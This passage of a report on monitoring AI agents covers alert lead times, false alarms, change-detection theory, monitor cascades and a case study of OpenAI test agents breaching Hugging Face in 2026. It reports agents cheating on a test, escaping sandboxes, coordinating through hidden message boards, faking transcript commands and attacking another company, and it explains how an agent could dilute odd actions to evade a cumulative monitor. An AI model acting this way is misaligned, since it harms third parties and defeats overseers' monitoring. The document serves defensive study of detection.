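However, false alarms also slow the response. If the company in the example made its monitor more sensitive, so that every alert came two hours earlier, the lead times would become 50, 8, 3 and −18 hours. With a two-hour response, it would stop three attacks instead of two. But if the extra false alarms stretched the response to five hours, C would succeed again. At nine hours B would succeed as well, and the company would stop only one attack. Making a monitor less sensitive has drawbacks too. Brooks and Correia found that when US forecasters appeared to put more emphasis on avoiding false tornado alarms in 2012, lead times and the share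 of tornadoes detected both fell.

How people handle alerts affects detection time at a given false alarm rate, even if they work at the same speed. Jiang and colleagues added simulated outbreaks to real emergency department records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. One of the systems they tested detected influenza sooner, at every false alarm rate, if officials waited for alerts on two consecutive days before investigating. Waiting adds a day, but it filters out isolated errors, so officials could use a lower alert threshold. The same rule works against an agent that finishes within an hour only if the second alert follows the first within minutes.

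Lead time can also be measured from an alert to when people would have noticed the problem without it. *A Generalization of the AMOC Curve* (Shen, Wong and Cooper, 2006) does this for disease outbreaks, using the time at which doctors would be expected to notice. In its simulated anthrax attacks, the system's advantage fell to less than half an hour once each patient had more than a 5% chance of a correct diagnosis, as long as false alarms stayed below one every ten hours. Some of GTG-1002's targets may also have noticed the agents before Anthropic did, so Anthropic's detection may have given them no lead time.

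### Scores that reward early alerts

Some researchers combine speed and false alarms in a single number instead of plotting a curve. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) describes the best-known example, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which is built from 58 files of data such as server activity and machine temperatures. Each known anomaly has a window around it, and only the first alert in that window earns credit. An alert at the start earns almost a full point, and the credit falls along an S-shaped curve to zero at the end. Alerts after the window lose points, as do missed windows and false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100, and one that never raises an alert scores zero.

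Users can change the weights to reflect how much each kind of error harms them. In Lavin and Ahmad's worked example, which uses the standard weights, a false alarm far from any window deducts about 0.11 points, so one early detection offsets nine false alarms. That ratio would be well worth accepting for an expensive factory machine that breaks down every few months. A security team could find it far too strict or far too lenient, depending on how much damage a missed attack would do.

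Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, call the benchmark's score "exceedingly difficult to interpret" and say almost nobody uses it. They also say a single line of code can solve most of the test problems. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) found many papers that discussed the score but only one that used it to evaluate anything. *SoftED* (2023) points out that the size of the windows depends on how many events the data contain, which nobody monitoring live activity knows in advance.

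Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, analyzed Numenta's score and 36 others mathematically. They listed nine properties that a sensible score should have, and none of the 37 had all nine. Numenta's score rewards earlier alarms, but it doesn't always reward having fewer false ones. A false alarm just after a window lowers the score much less than one far away, so two false alarms just after a window can lower it less than a single distant one.

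*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry* (2026) still uses the score because ordinary metrics such as precision do not measure timing.

A smooth curve suits an attack only if the harm grows smoothly. When an intruder is slowly copying a database, each minute of warning saves some records, but even then it would be simpler to estimate how many records the alert could have saved than to pick weights for an S-shaped curve. If an agent is about to delete the database, an alert that comes a minute too late for the team to stop it is no more useful than one that comes an hour too late. The timely detection rate handles this case better than a smooth curve does.

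### The fastest possible detector

The theory of quickest change detection shows how early an ideal monitor could raise the alarm in a simplified case, where a stream of events switches from one statistical pattern to another at an unknown moment.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method now called CUSUM (cumulative sum). For example, suppose a monitor labels each action on an account as odd or ordinary. One action in ten is odd when the owner is using the account, and one in five when an attacker is. The monitor keeps a running total. Each odd action adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, and each ordinary action subtracts ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.12, but the total never goes below zero. While the owner is using the account, the total keeps falling back to zero. Once an attacker takes over, it rises by about 0.044 per action on average, and the monitor raises an alert when it passes a threshold.

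That average climb is the information each event carries about the change, which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence and write as *D*. Let *g* be the mean number of events between false alarms. In 1971 Gary Lorden showed that when false alarms are rare, the smallest achievable delay, measured in the worst case, is roughly

delay ≈ ln(*g*) / *D* events.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, credits him with the first theory of this worst-case problem and with the proof that Page's method approaches the limit as false alarms become rarer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition that a detector must collect ln(*g*) units of evidence before raising an alarm to keep false alarms that rare, and that each event supplies *D* units.

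If *g* is 1,000,000 and *D* is 0.05, close to the value in the example, the natural logarithm of *g* is about 13.8, so the delay is about 276 events. That is 4.6 hours at one event a minute, or 28 seconds at ten events a second.

The faster stream also produces false alarms more often, because *g* is measured in events, not hours. At one false alarm per million events, a stream of one event a minute produces a false alarm every two years or so, while a stream of ten events a second produces one every 28 hours. Restoring the two-year interval for the faster stream would require a *g* of 600 million. The delay would rise only to about 404 events, or 40 seconds, because it grows with the logarithm of *g*.

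The frequency of false alarms depends on the harmless events, and the delay depends on the attacker's events. A defender therefore does best when a fast agent takes over a quiet account. The monitor could then detect the takeover with a 28-second delay and raise only one false alarm in nearly two years. This supports the optimists' argument that an agent's speed makes it easier to detect. But a company with 10,000 such accounts would get about 14 false alarms a day, and whether that is tolerable depends on how rare real attacks are.

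The delay depends much more on the strength of the signs than on the choice of *g*. In the example, halving *D* doubles the delay to about 553 events, while making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 46. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains that *D* reflects how faint or sharp the change is, so an intruder who behaves almost like the account's owner takes a very long time to detect.

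We can also use the formula to calculate how strong the signs would have to be for a monitor to raise an alert within a given time. In the Sysdig intrusion, 91 seconds passed between the first login to the bastion and the critical point. If the agent issued a command every three seconds, a monitor would have seen about 30 commands in that time. To raise an alert within 30 commands with the same *g*, it would need a *D* of at least 0.46, about nine times the value in the example. At 0.46, the alert would come at about the critical point, leaving no time to respond. The monitor would therefore need signs that almost never appear in honest work, such as a login with a key from an address that has never used it.

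All of this assumes that events are independent and that both patterns are known in advance. Real events often aren't independent. A script with an outdated password can produce fifty failed logins in a row, and a monitor that treats them as independent evidence will raise far more false alarms than the formula predicts. The theory also assumes that the new pattern continues until the monitor detects it, but an attacker who needs only 100 actions may finish before the total reaches the threshold.

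The second assumption fails when an attacker adapts, as Provost warned that fraudsters do. In the example, six ordinary actions cancel out one odd action. An agent that needs 50 odd actions could mix in 300 ordinary ones, such as opening files the owner often uses, and the total would probably never reach the threshold. At ten actions a second, the extra actions would add only half a minute, but a monitor that also counted actions would detect the burst. To avoid that, the agent would have to slow down to the owner's pace. At one action a minute, the attack would take nearly six hours, giving the defenders more time to find it another way.

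## Warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, is the best-documented case for calculating how much lead time real warnings give. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform in July 2026 while taking a test, and both companies have published chronologies with many entries exact to the minute. Staff or monitors at OpenAI detected something wrong four times, three of them before the break-in. People who have studied the case disagree about whether those three detections amounted to a warning.

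### Agents that cheated on a test

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent has to use a specific flaw to retrieve a secret string, the "flag", from a target program. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it left out safeguards that are in the models it offers customers. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, a package service on OpenAI's network that could reach the internet.

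Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another during the incident were among the 198.

Hugging Face's investigators inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research work at its offices for six days and read the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to compute the flag, but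 wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the flag.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

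### What OpenAI noticed

The trouble started during training in May, when agents discovered that they could leave files in Artifactory for other agents to read and began to use it as an improvised message board. On 26 May they found a way to reach the internet through it. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and several cases of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not say whether the team told anyone. It admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not yet understand what these discoveries meant for containing its models.

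At 20:15 UTC on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited another flaw and became administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a security monitor alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a machine tries many network addresses or ports to find services it can reach. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

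The run went on for another week. Two days after the alert, agents gained a lasting ability to run their own code inside Artifactory. By late 4 July they had produced so much traffic that the service stopped working. A monitor raised an alert on 5 July, and at 19:50 responders opened a security incident. They found unauthorised user accounts and plugins, took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators. A rebuilt version came online at 01:16 on 6 July. The rebuild wiped the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer, JFrog, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

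OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. But OpenAI's responders had identified the board eight days earlier, so their finding seems never to have reached those leaders. The leaders treated the outage as a software vulnerability and fixed the flaw the agents had used, but the agents found another.

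The attack on Hugging Face then unfolded over less than a week:

- 8 July, 00:06. Agents reach the internet again. By 16:01 they have a new message board, this time made from the names of folders.
- 9 July. They take over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and use it as a base outside OpenAI.
- 10 July, 09:41. An agent shares 14 Hugging Face user credentials that it has found in a public dataset.
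- 11 July, 04:38. A malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face server disclose its secrets, including production credentials.
- 11 July, 16:07. Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server.
- Around midnight on 11 July. They gain administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines that Hugging Face manages together.
- 13 July, 00:50. They copy private source code.
- 13 July, 14:14. Investigators' last recorded action, after Hugging Face cut off access.

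When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI found out, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*.

At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitor flagged unusual requests to OpenAI's identity systems. The requests came from agents attacking OpenAI's own network. OpenAI describes this attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third party. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same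 incident, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

### Lead times from each sign

The table gives the time from each sign to four possible critical points. A negative figure means that the sign came afterwards.

| Sign at OpenAI | Internet access (8 July, 00:06) | First secrets disclosed (11 July, 04:38) | First command run (11 July, 16:07) | Cluster administration (11 July, about midnight) |
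|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team sees the message board and internet access, about 26 May | about 6 weeks | about 6½ weeks | about 6½ weeks | about 6½ weeks |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | 10–11 days | 13–14 days | 14–15 days | 14–15 days |
| Alert after the outage, 5 July | 2.2 days | 5.4 days | 5.8 days | 6.2 days |
| Identity alert, 19 July | −11.5 days | −8.3 days | −7.8 days | −7.5 days |

The figures for 27 June are ranges because OpenAI gives the date of that alert but not the hour. For 5 July, the table counts from 19:50, when responders opened the incident. A fair test would have fixed these critical points in advance, which nobody did, but the choice makes little difference because the first three signs came before all four points and the last came after all of them.

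Hugging Face and OpenAI give different times for some events because their clocks or definitions do not fully agree. Hugging Face puts the takeover of its clusters at 22:43, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, over an hour earlier than OpenAI does. Hugging Face also says the agents were running commands on the Modal application at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first command to 08:30. Differences of this size do not matter when the lead time is two weeks, but they could affect whether a monitor that warns an hour or two ahead counts as a success.

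OpenAI had more than enough time to respond to the earlier alerts. On 19 July, its staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. An equally fast response on 27 June or 5 July would have left days to spare, if it had also kept the problem from coming back.

But the same response was too slow to protect OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43 on 19 July, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store of passwords and keys. These included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. If we treat 14:43 as the critical point, the usable margin was about minus two hours and 54 minutes. At 15:59 the agents broke out of their container and took control of the machine it ran on.

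OpenAI's response took between five and a half hours and ten days, depending on what counts as stopping the activity. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July it found another version of the model still running.

The three alerts came on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July. OpenAI does not say whether the weekend timing affected how its staff handled them.

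### Whether an earlier compromise is a warning

The long lead times in the table depend on counting the events from May to July as one incident, and there are good reasons to count them separately. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs that OpenAI started after the rebuild, and they escaped through a different flaw. They couldn't read the old message board because the rebuild had erased it. On 26 May some agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there, but they were working on an unrelated task, and OpenAI has found no evidence linking that activity to the July breach. If only alerts about the July runs count as warnings, OpenAI's first warning came on 19 July, more than eight days after secrets first leaked from Hugging Face's servers.

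However, the rebuild did not remove the underlying cause. OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the period when agents could use the message board and reach the internet through Artifactory. When the company later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Its staff had therefore seen the behaviour in May while the model was still learning it.

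Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough by itself to prevent the breach. On 5 July OpenAI went further, taking the whole service offline and closing the known route to administrator access, but agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. To prevent the breach, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the evaluations off until it understood why agents kept attacking Artifactory, or restart them with much closer monitoring.

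The early signs were therefore evidence that the danger was likely to return, but they didn't indicate when or whom it would affect. They were still much stronger evidence than a test showing that a model could break out of a sandbox, because agents had actually taken over part of OpenAI's network. A security team can decide that a test is unsafe to restart without knowing the next target.

The pattern looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Investigators picked out these signs after they knew about the breach, and OpenAI has not published how many similar staff observations from the same months were not followed by anything serious. Some of those observations may have looked just as worrying.

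### Eleven days without an alert

OpenAI's published chronology lists no alert about the agents between 8 July and noon on 19 July, although they left a very large number of traces. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them through Artifactory. By 20 July, the part of Artifactory that served as the main message board held about 20 million files and folders. Wijk and colleagues estimate from a sample that more than 90% of the non-message entries came from agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks.

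Heavy traffic had crashed the same service on 4 July, but a few days later nobody noticed that agents were filling it with messages again. This counts against the argument that fast agents are easy to detect because they generate so much activity. The volume of activity helps defenders only if a monitor measures it and somebody has decided what level is abnormal.

The agents' written reasoning was even clearer evidence. One agent found the board, declined to take part and wrote that this was "clearly infrastructure hacking". Others wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task, but carried on. OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on these evaluations. It says the version it uses now would have caught the activity more than a day before the breach.

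The records of the agents' commands were less trustworthy than their reasoning. Some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were obvious, small-scale tests, and the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automatic scorer and did not mention deceiving people. But the same trick could have misled a monitor that relied only on the recorded commands. To detect it, the monitor would have needed to compare those commands with separate logs.

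### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion a week before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Hugging Face had only its own logs, while OpenAI controlled the machines the agents ran on and could read all of their reasoning. OpenAI had better access to evidence but did not detect the intrusion earlier, because it was not looking at most of that evidence.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the attack. A language model sorts the company's security telemetry, and the alarm came from linking several signals. According to SANS, a security training organisation, each of the agents' early probes was too weak to justify escalation. Optimists argue that AI can link signals that look harmless individually, and here it did so in a real attack.

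The alert did not get the attention it needed. Miggo's *An autonomous agent ran 17,600 actions against Hugging Face*, a security vendor's account, concludes that "the detection logic worked" but that the system gave the alert too low a severity. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* likewise reports that the system linked the signals but did not escalate the alert to the on-call team. In noze's interpretation, however, several security tools produced signals, but nothing combined them while the attack was running. Hugging Face's disclosure supports the view that the system linked the signals, although it may have done so late. Miggo and noze agree that the severity was too low.

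The timing made this worse, because the agents broke in on a Saturday. Investigators recovered roughly 17,600 actions, of which 7,677 took place that day. Hugging Face cut off access on Monday 13 July. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests this did not happen reliably before.

Hugging Face's disclosure does not give the time of the company's first alert. Hugging Face published a much longer chronology, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, but the summaries of it by Schneier and noze do not give that time either. We therefore cannot calculate the lead time on the target's side from these sources, even though this is the best-documented case.

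The other published times show how long defenders could have had with a prompt alert. Almost 58 hours passed between the first disclosure of secrets and the last recorded action. If defenders had started responding at the first disclosure, they would have had about eleven and a half hours before the agents ran their first command. If they had started at the first command, they would still have had six and a half to eight hours to stop the agents from taking over a cluster, depending on whose timeline we use. In the Sysdig case, defenders had five and a half minutes after the first use of a stolen credential.

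Whether Hugging Face responded in time depends on the harm. It was too late to stop the agents from harvesting credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and messaging platform. But the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to be connected with the test and a related one. They proposed a change to one of the company's private code repositories, but it never became part of any released software. Hugging Face also cut off access before the agents had tampered with models or packages that other people download. That is a weak success, because the agents wanted information about a test and showed little interest in sabotage.

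Chance may also have helped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that an AI-assisted analysis had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that something outside the agents probably shut them down, but they don't know what. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes independent records that fit this account. A threat intelligence team's monitoring picked up two public repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen files, and the uploads ended at 01:38 that night. Hugging Face still had to stop the remaining agents, which harvested more credentials on Sunday afternoon and copied the source code early on Monday.

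When the company investigated the intrusion, its staff first asked leading commercial models to analyse the logs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. They needed the analysis because the agents had encrypted much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after reproducing the key. A defender without such a model ready would take longer to learn which passwords to cancel.

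### A failure to respond or a failure to detect

Some people conclude that detection worked at both companies but the response failed. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within about a day of the June takeover of Artifactory, and its staff correctly traced the cause. Hugging Face's system linked the signals. If this view is right, the remedy is mostly clear organisational rules about which alerts wake somebody and who has the authority to stop a run. OpenAI has been writing such rules since the incident.

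Others would answer that an alert is not a warning unless people can understand what it means. A port sweep is normal during a test that asks agents to hack into things. Nothing in the alert indicated that hundreds of agents would soon be cooperating, or that they would attack another company. Detection also includes rating severity correctly, so a monitor that labels a serious intrusion as minor has partly failed. Faster paging would not help much with alerts that nobody can interpret. This view favours monitors that can explain what an agent is trying to do, for instance by reading its reasoning.

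The evidence points to different failures at different times. On 27 June the response failed. Staff had incomplete information, but they knew that agents under test were using a shared service to get into the network. OpenAI could have stopped the test and repeated it later, so a false alarm would probably have done little damage compared with the possible harm. By 5 July the problem was a wrong diagnosis, made by people who lacked a fact their colleagues already had. Between 8 and 19 July, OpenAI did not detect the activity. Hugging Face detected the attack but misjudged how serious it was.

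OpenAI wrote in its blog post that the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it published the same day, it wrote that they "could have".

This disagreement greatly affects any score based on the first alert. If we count from the port sweep, OpenAI had about two weeks of lead time before the first disclosure of secrets, but if we count only alerts about the July runs, the first alert came eight days after the disclosure. The timely detection rate depends less on this choice, because it requires an action that stops the activity before the critical point. OpenAI took no such action, so the intrusion counts as a failure whichever sign we start from.

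Outsiders have been able to check only part of the story. The independent analysis by METR and Redwood Research, which runs to 91 pages according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), concentrates on what the agents did from 7 July onwards. The researchers saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser. How much the response is to blame depends heavily on what the on-call staff knew on 27 June and why they let the run continue, and OpenAI has not published their reasons.

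## False alarms and the rarity of real attacks

The 27 June alert at OpenAI was easy to dismiss because a port sweep during a hacking test is usually harmless. Anyone who watches for attacks has a similar problem. Nearly all the activity they monitor is harmless, so even a very accurate monitor can raise a thousand false alerts for every real one.

### The base-rate argument

Suppose an AI company handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 10 are hostile. Its monitor catches 99% of the hostile sessions and flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. The monitor will raise about 10,000 false alerts a day and about 10 true ones, so only about 0.1% of its alerts will be true. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs more than 200 full-time reviewers.

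Most people expect a monitor that catches 99% of attacks to be right most of the time. They overlook how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The formula for precision shows why the rarity matters so much:

precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the share of sessions that are hostile (the base rate), *d* is the share of hostile sessions the monitor catches, and *f* is the false alarm rate. When *b* is one in a million, precision depends almost entirely on *f*. A monitor that caught every attack would find one more every ten days, but its precision would still be about 0.1%. To raise precision to 50%, the company would have to cut *f* to about one in a million, a thousand times lower. Ten times as many attacks would raise precision only to 1%.

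*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this argument to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector flagged all of those traces and raised false alarms on one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised false alarms on one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. He doubted that real detectors could reach the rate of one in 100,000 while still catching most intrusions.

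Two decades later, most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around one in 100, and only rare exceptions reached one in 1,000, according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022). At one in 100, the company in the example would get 100,000 false alerts a day.

Published test results can hide the problem when attacks are more common in the test data than in real use. If half the sessions in a test are attacks, the example monitor has a precision of 99.9%, but in real use its precision would be 0.1%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision is misleading in such cases and recommends discussing how much work the false alarms would create. It is just as uninformative to report that a monitor is almost always right when it raises no alert, because with one hostile session in a million, a monitor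 that never raised an alert would be right 99.9999% of the time.

A false alarm rate also means little without its unit. If a session has 200 commands and the errors are independent, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per command will wrongly flag about 18% of harmless sessions, compared with 0.1% for a monitor whose rate is 0.1% per session.

The example monitor is still useful despite its false alarms. It narrows 10 million sessions down to 10,000, and a flagged session is about a thousand times more likely to be hostile than an average one. Decoys avoid most of the false-alarm problem because they have almost no honest visitors, so the base rate of hostile visits is high.

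### The price of an earlier warning

A company can get earlier warnings by lowering the alert threshold. Early signs are weak mostly because honest people produce them too, so a lower threshold also causes more false alarms. The previous chapters explained the theory of this trade-off, but the number of people available to read the alerts also matters. The table gives invented figures for the same company, with a team that can check 1,000 alerts a day.

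| The monitor raises an alert at | False alarm rate | False alerts a day | Attacks flagged, out of 10 | Warning before the theft | Attacks whose alert somebody reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk copying of data | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 5 | 2 minutes | 5 |
| Use of a suspicious login | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 40 minutes | about 8 |
| Scanning | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 10 | 3 hours | one every ten days |

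The lowest threshold flags every attack and gives the most lead time, but the team can read only one alert in a hundred, so nearly all the warnings go unread. The highest threshold gives the team two minutes, which is too little time for a person to do much. The middle one works best here if the team keeps up with the alerts, but if alerts wait an hour in the queue, all eight warnings come too late.

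Anthropic gives a real example of the trade-off in its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company changed one of its internal monitors so that the monitoring model reasons before giving a verdict. In 69 test runs where an agent had completed a covert side task, the monitor's catch rate rose from 70% to 93%. The share of ordinary internal traffic it flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 1%. That is probably a good trade, but it leaves more than three times as many flags to sort through.

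### Cascades and the errors they share

The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute is applied to everything and one that uses more is applied only to what the first flagged. OpenAI's internal system works this way. Suppose the company in the example adds a second check with the same error rates as the first. If their errors are independent, the second check clears all but 10 of the 10,000 false alerts and keeps nearly all the true ones, raising precision from 0.1% to about 50%.

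Now suppose one in ten of the false alerts comes from a session that closely resembles an attack, such as a commissioned security test, and the second check flags all of those too. About 1,000 false alerts remain, and precision is only 1%. If such sessions make up only one in a hundred of the false alerts, precision is still only 8%.

A second check adds more if it uses different evidence, as OpenAI's later stages do when they compare a transcript with network logs. Reading the same transcript more carefully won't help much, because the transcript may not show whether the target agreed to the test.

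Cascades can also lose real incidents, since each stage may discard something the previous one caught. Anthropic's second stage drops 95% of the flags from the monitor described above. Of every 100,000 exchanges this monitor checks, it would flag about 1,000, and the second stage would keep about 50 of those. Software then groups and summarises the most worrying ones, and researchers read about 50 agent transcripts a week across the whole system.

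The system saves a great deal of labour, but it has missed real incidents. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitors flagged both cases, but neither reached a researcher through the system. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. The company also hid five transcripts from a security exercise in a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four of them. Five transcripts are too few to say much about the true detection rate, and Anthropic regularly changes the filters without measuring how many real cases the new versions miss.

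*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag simulated attacks but not how often the later filters pass those attacks on to a human reviewer. Without this figure, outsiders can't calculate how well the whole cascade of monitors, filters and reviewers works. The paper asks companies to publish that figure, along with how often reviewers then escalate the case and how long detection takes.

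Two monitors can miss the same attacks as well as raise the same false alarms. In one of the cybersecurity tests that went wrong, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later found that its new reasoning-based offline monitors would have missed this incident because they treated the model's claim as true. A second monitor that reads the same reasoning might not have helped. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, which is a good reason to combine different kinds of monitor.

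The random 5% of unflagged activity that OpenAI forwards can reveal a common kind of misbehaviour that its first stage misses. But any particular item the first stage misses has only a one in twenty chance of being caught this way, so the sample is a poor defence against a single rare attack.

Random sampling works better against long attacks than short ones. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the share of internal traffic read by Anthropic's monitors ranged from everything in one category to 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic, with 0.2% for less common uses of tools. At 0.2%, a monitor has a one in 500 chance of reading a single harmful exchange. If an attack takes 500 exchanges, the monitor has about a 63% chance of reading at least one, though that one may look harmless. Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of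 its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August.

### Scoring accounts and waiting for more evidence

A company can also judge whole accounts instead of single sessions or messages. Suppose an honest customer has 50 sessions a month, and each session has a 0.1% chance of a false alert. If the company acts on any alert, it will wrongly suspect about 5% of such customers every month. If it waits for three alerts, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly suspect about one in 53,000 each month. An attacker with ten hostile sessions would almost certainly still trigger three alerts.

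As with cascades, the calculation fails when the errors have a common cause. Among a million customers, chance alone would put about 19 honest accounts on the month's list. If another 1,000 customers are professional security testers who set off the monitor every week, the list grows to over 1,000 names, nearly all testers. Attackers can also spread their sessions over many accounts so no account gets three alerts.

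Waiting for the third alert also uses up lead time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies based on how long to wait before acting. Acting on every signal wastes resources because most are false, while ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. Waiting suits a slow intrusion much better than one like the Sysdig case, where the attacker copied a database within minutes of first using a stolen credential.

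Linking signals over a longer period can still catch attacks that would otherwise be missed. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's stolen key or account against that same customer, and it caught several of these cases only by looking across many requests over time. Each request came from a legitimate account and may have looked like the customer's ordinary work. Anthropic can link requests this way only if it keeps the earlier ones.

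### Language models as reviewers

Language models can do much of the checking that would otherwise need those 200 people. They can read a long transcript, look up what the agent was told to do and discard an alert that has an obvious innocent explanation. Hugging Face's alert system, which caught the July intrusion but underrated its severity, relies on such a model.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the workload of investigating alerts can be manageable. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system that used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review the company's internal coding agents after each session. Over five months, it examined tens of millions of agent runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day, which a small team could investigate properly. Many of the alerts came from people deliberately testing the system.

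A low number of alerts may mean the monitor is precise or that it misses a lot. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged everything employees flagged independently, but GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also did not publish detection rates for its newer monitors, though those built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna. Some of Sol's advantage came from instructions OpenAI had tuned for it.

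Anthropic has published an unusually complete count of flagged transcripts from another field, biology. For eleven months, a setting accidentally switched off the biological safeguards for contractors rating and testing its models, as well as the logging of anything the safeguards flagged. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search about 133 million exchanges for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

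That is about nine flags per million exchanges, slightly below the rate that Axelsson thought might be unattainable. The same rate would be much harder to achieve in cybersecurity monitoring, because programmers routinely discuss passwords, servers and software flaws, while contractors probably have little reason to discuss dangerous biology unless they are testing the safeguards. Nobody knows how many harmful exchanges, if any, the search missed.

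### Security work that looks like an attack

The contractor search also shows that even an accurate monitor can mostly flag authorized testers. Of the 1,197 flagged transcripts, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the rest came from contractors whose job was to probe the safeguards. Only 62 had nothing to do with such testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. In one sense the classifier made few mistakes, because most of the people it flagged were trying to get harmful answers.

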